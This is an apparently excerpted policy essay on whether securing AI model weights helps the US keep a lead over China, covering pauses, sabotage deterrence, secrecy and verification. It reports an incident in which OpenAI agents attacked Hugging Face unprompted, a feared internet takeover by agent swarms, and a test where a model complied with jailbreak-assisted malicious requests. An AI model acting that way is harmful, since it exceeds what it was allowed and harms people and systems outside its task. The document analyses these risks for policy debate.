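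Weak security can speed up the race too. A lab that expects China to steal each of its models can stay ahead only by finishing the next one sooner. A theft also turns a large lead into a close race, which may be more dangerous than a race in which the winner gains more.

### A lead as time for caution

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that close competition discourages safety work. If Chinese models are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries feel more pressure to release products before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

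Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a similar argument about governments in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They fear that officials in a close race would accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of an AI system rather than let a rival win. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

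Anthropic points out that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of last year. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese labs take fewer precautions, but they don't show that a close race is the reason, since the labs might be just as careless if they were two years behind.

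A lead gives a country time for caution only if the country can rely on keeping it. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and want to pause for three months to make their next model safer, while China continues at full speed. With the values above, a theft would cut the lead to 2.4 months, so the pause would leave America slightly behind. The chance of a theft is 50% without good security and 10% with it. A government would find the pause much easier to approve at the lower risk.

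Security also changes how much of its lead America would lose by pausing. At present, an American slowdown slows Chinese labs too, because they follow American advances. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not. If American labs blocked every form of copying, China would no longer slow down with them, and a six-month halt would shorten the American lead by the full six months. But if the lead had already grown to 13 or 14 months, America would still be seven or eight months ahead afterwards, about as far as it is now. That growth would take time, so if America tightened security and halted immediately, it would lose the six months from today's shorter lead.

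ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow its labs through regulation without an agreement with China. Parrack (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, based on America's ninefold advantage in compute. He argues that as AI improves, a country can increasingly turn spare chips into AI researchers and faster experiments, so the chips matter more than a few months of research.

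Whether any realistic lead is long enough depends on how much time safety work needs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, which roughly matches the 12-to-24-month lead his company wants. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years. He thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary because no American lead is likely to last that long. Protecting the lead could provide most of the time needed if Amodei is right, but at best time to negotiate if Lifland is right.

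### Whether leaders have used their lead

In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

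An Anthropic co-founder proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not want to give up the lead to do this. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he combined the plan with limits on China's access to chips, measures against distillation and stronger protection against model theft.

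The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support. Trump refused, and the voluntary accord he signed with technology companies later that month did not commit them to slowing down. The United States has therefore not used its lead to be more cautious, although some of its companies have used a little of theirs that way.

Anthropic has gone furthest. It held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably cost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic wanted the extra six weeks to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. The company has set up highly restricted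 computing clusters for its most sensitive models, found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, and begun replacing outside software with its own. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models and that Amodei called the delays costly.

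Lifland's group modelled how much time these steps would buy before AI reached two milestones.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A 60-to-90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these figures are medians from wide ranges. The group wants a much longer slowdown, so it has little reason to exaggerate what Anthropic has done. If the estimate is roughly right, a lab can delay a training run by six weeks to protect its weights and lose very little time to its competitors,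 but the delay also gives safety researchers very little extra time.

Tech Trenches doubts that the delay was significant, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule. Anthropic's share price rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, and the company had released new versions of its best models earlier that month. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something.

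These events only partly support the claim that a lead makes companies careful. Amodei called for a slowdown because of an accident and faster progress, and the American lead had not grown. A lead may allow companies to be cautious, but they didn't want to be until they had a scare. The delays also mainly reduced Anthropic's lead over its American rivals, not America's lead over China.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that a leading company can do more to raise standards but also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead pushes others to race towards superintelligence, while the safety standards it sets remain far too low. The same objection applies to a national lead, because American progress may alarm China more than American caution reassures it.

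### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that China would let America build an overwhelming lead. They expect a country that fell far behind to fear that its rival would use superintelligence against it or lose control of it, and to sabotage the rival's project before either could happen. If every major power knows this, they argue, none will dare to rush to build superintelligence. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

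The paper describes a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. A state spies on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. It steals weights or secretly damages training, for example by making chips fail more often.
3. It openly attacks data centers or their power plants through computer networks.
4. It attacks them with missiles or other physical force.
5. It attacks many data centers, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

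Strong security would block much of what a state could do on the lower steps of escalation, because the people and software that keep thieves away from the weights also keep out saboteurs. Hendrycks and colleagues compare heavily fortified data centers to defences against nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union limited those defences by treaty in 1972 so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues would like a similar understanding that neither side will fortify its largest AI data centers.

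They also think full fortification is impractical. Building underground would take three to five times as long as an ordinary data center and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. The SL5 designs are much less ambitious because they are meant to stop theft, and a missile could still destroy the building.

Mutual deterrence may work worst when labs are hard to infiltrate but easy to bomb. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it would be good if mutual deterrence slowed both countries down. But it also argues that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest only on the threat of missile strikes, which would be "dangerously unstable". China would then have to choose between accepting American dominance and risking a war.

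It doesn't follow that America should leave its labs poorly protected. An intruder who can reach a model to damage it can often copy it too, and the paper lists the theft of weights as a step on the ladder. Leaving a lab vulnerable might therefore let China take its model without deterring anyone. The paper also recommends protecting weights from terrorists and small hostile states. A lab can try to stop criminals without stopping the best Chinese operations, but Russia could also exploit any weakness left open to China.

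It is uncertain whether such deterrence already exists, as Hendrycks and colleagues claim. Their main examples are nuclear weapons and Stuxnet, a computer program that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but they note that training runs often turn out unpredictably, which makes secret sabotage hard to detect. The threat of sabotage can deter a lab only if the lab knows that somebody is prepared to carry it out, and a lab that blames its own engineers for a failed run will try again.

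The appearance of tighter security could also alarm China. The paper warns that Beijing would see a government project in a guarded desert compound as a bid for dominance, and that rumours of fortification alone could cause fear. Protecting several commercial labs to a published standard would look less threatening than moving their best researchers to a secret site.

### What secrecy hides

Labs with stricter security may also tell the public less. Toner warned senators in April that worries about intellectual property must not become an excuse for withholding information about risks. A company could withhold an embarrassing test result by calling it a security matter, and outsiders would have trouble proving otherwise.

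Toner proposes matching what a lab discloses to who needs it. Companies could publish information about the goals they train their models to pursue. Test results on cyberattacks or biological weapons could go to the government alone. For anything more sensitive, an independent auditor could work inside the lab's buildings under a confidentiality agreement. Toner also points out that companies' secrets are already exposed to spies wherever the companies keep them, so storing a copy on a well-protected government system might add little risk.

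Toner fears that a runaway cycle of AI improving AI could begin in secret unless labs report how far they have automated their own research. A government that doesn't know about such a cycle can't decide whether to give up part of the national lead to slow it down.

Amodei's proposal for evaluators with employee-like access would partly solve this problem, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They can check whether a lab does what it claims, which readers of a published report can't do. But each evaluator is another person with access whom a foreign intelligence service might try to recruit. A lab that wants both good oversight and strong security would have to vet evaluators as strictly as its own staff and keep their number small.

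### Agreements between two closed programs

If Americans can't confirm that Anthropic delayed a training run, Beijing has even less chance. Chinese officials are also unlikely to trust an American evaluator. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a treaty to halt dangerous AI would be worthless without a way to verify it, because each side would assume the other was continuing in secret.

Governments now learn about foreign AI projects partly by spying on them. According to the paper, a previously unknown flaw in iPhones or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Better security would prevent much of this spying, so a country that secured its labs would have to reassure its rival in some other way.

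An AI system could inspect a lab's code and commands on site and report only whether the lab has kept to the agreement. This would avoid using a human inspector, who might learn or leak secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues call this speculative. Both countries would have to trust the system, and each lab would have to allow a program approved by its rival onto its most protected computers.

Strict security could also make inspection easier. If a lab keeps its frontier weights in a few enclaves that run only approved code, inspectors have fewer places to check and can review records of what ran there. A lab with copies of its models scattered across many data centers would find it much harder to prove that it had stopped training.

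The two governments have taken a small first step. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Amodei welcomed the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation. The hotline requires little of either country, since each can warn the other about an accident without opening its data centers to inspection.

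Anthropic says talks with China are most likely to succeed when America has a large lead, which would give Washington more leverage. But a country far behind may refuse any agreement that would keep it in second place, and the country in front may see little reason to offer a deal. The September talks began when the lead was about six to eight months, so starting them did not require a large lead, though a more demanding agreement may.

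Lifland wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American labs would resume work as slowly as they could without losing. Good security would make the pause less risky, because China could not use the time to steal the models that America's remaining lead depended on.

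### Those who reject the race, and the view from Beijing

Some critics, including Bauschard (2026) in *The Race to What?*, think the discussion starts from the wrong question. Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it would mean to lead in AI, by how much and for how long. He doubts that a slightly better model would bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy, alliances and engineers also matter. He also asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume that America would still control an AI powerful enough to provide it.

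Better security doesn't resolve Bauschard's last question, because a lab could keep its weights from China and still build a model it can't control, in which case being first would be no advantage. His objection is weaker against protecting models that people can already use to do harm, such as those that are good at hacking. America benefits from keeping such models from a hostile state whether or not there is a race to win.

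The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the competition will have no winners and many losers. It says the race narrative assumes that whoever first builds something like human-level AI will use it for strategic gain. It traces American export controls to the beliefs that governments can control AI by restricting chips and that America should use the technologies it dominates as choke points. Abiri, who argues against giving up safety rules for the race, also rejects the idea that there is a single prize to win.

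Chinese state media see American caution as another restriction on China. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the blogger Alberto, quotes the Global Times, a state newspaper, which called Amodei's September plan an attempt to hold back China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and shut China out of global AI governance. This reading has some basis, since Amodei proposes tightening chip controls on China while asking it to cooperate on safety.

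The newspaper does not reliably reflect what Chinese researchers think. Anthropic says that growing numbers of people in China's AI labs and policy community worry about safety. But the Chinese government decides whether to cooperate, and it may see any measure that preserves the American lead as hostile.

Protecting model weights should be easier to justify to Beijing than limiting chip sales. Chip controls stop Chinese companies from buying a product that others may buy, whereas security stops them from stealing weights and leaves them free to build equally good models themselves. Better security at American labs is therefore among the least provocative ways for the United States to keep its lead without making talks harder.

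### If both countries secure their labs

Chinese labs that stop publishing their models have reason to tighten their security too. If Chinese labs did so, the stakes in the example would be 34% higher than if neither country had good security, because neither could expect to catch up by stealing the other's work. The lead would then depend mostly on chips and research, where America has the advantage, so China might conclude that it had to build many more chips or start a national project.

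Each government would also know less about the other. If American officials could no longer tell whether China was one month behind or six, they would find it safer to assume one month, and would be less willing to accept delays for the sake of caution. Chinese officials might suspect that American labs were hiding a model far better than any they had released.

On the other hand, if both countries had strong security, neither could catch up overnight by stealing the other's models. A government that knew roughly how many chips its rival had could estimate how fast the rival might progress, and a theft would not suddenly make that estimate useless. Security would also protect both countries against sabotage that they might blame on each other, and keep criminals from stealing their closed models.

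Good security in both countries might matter most if they agreed to slow AI development. Inspectors can look for a large training run because it uses many chips and a lot of electricity for months, but stealing a model requires no training run. If American labs had already built a model above the agreed limit and locked it away, a Chinese lab could pass the limit by copying one file, and an inspector counting chips would see nothing unusual. An agreement that covered only chips and training would leave this gap unless both countries also protected their existing models.
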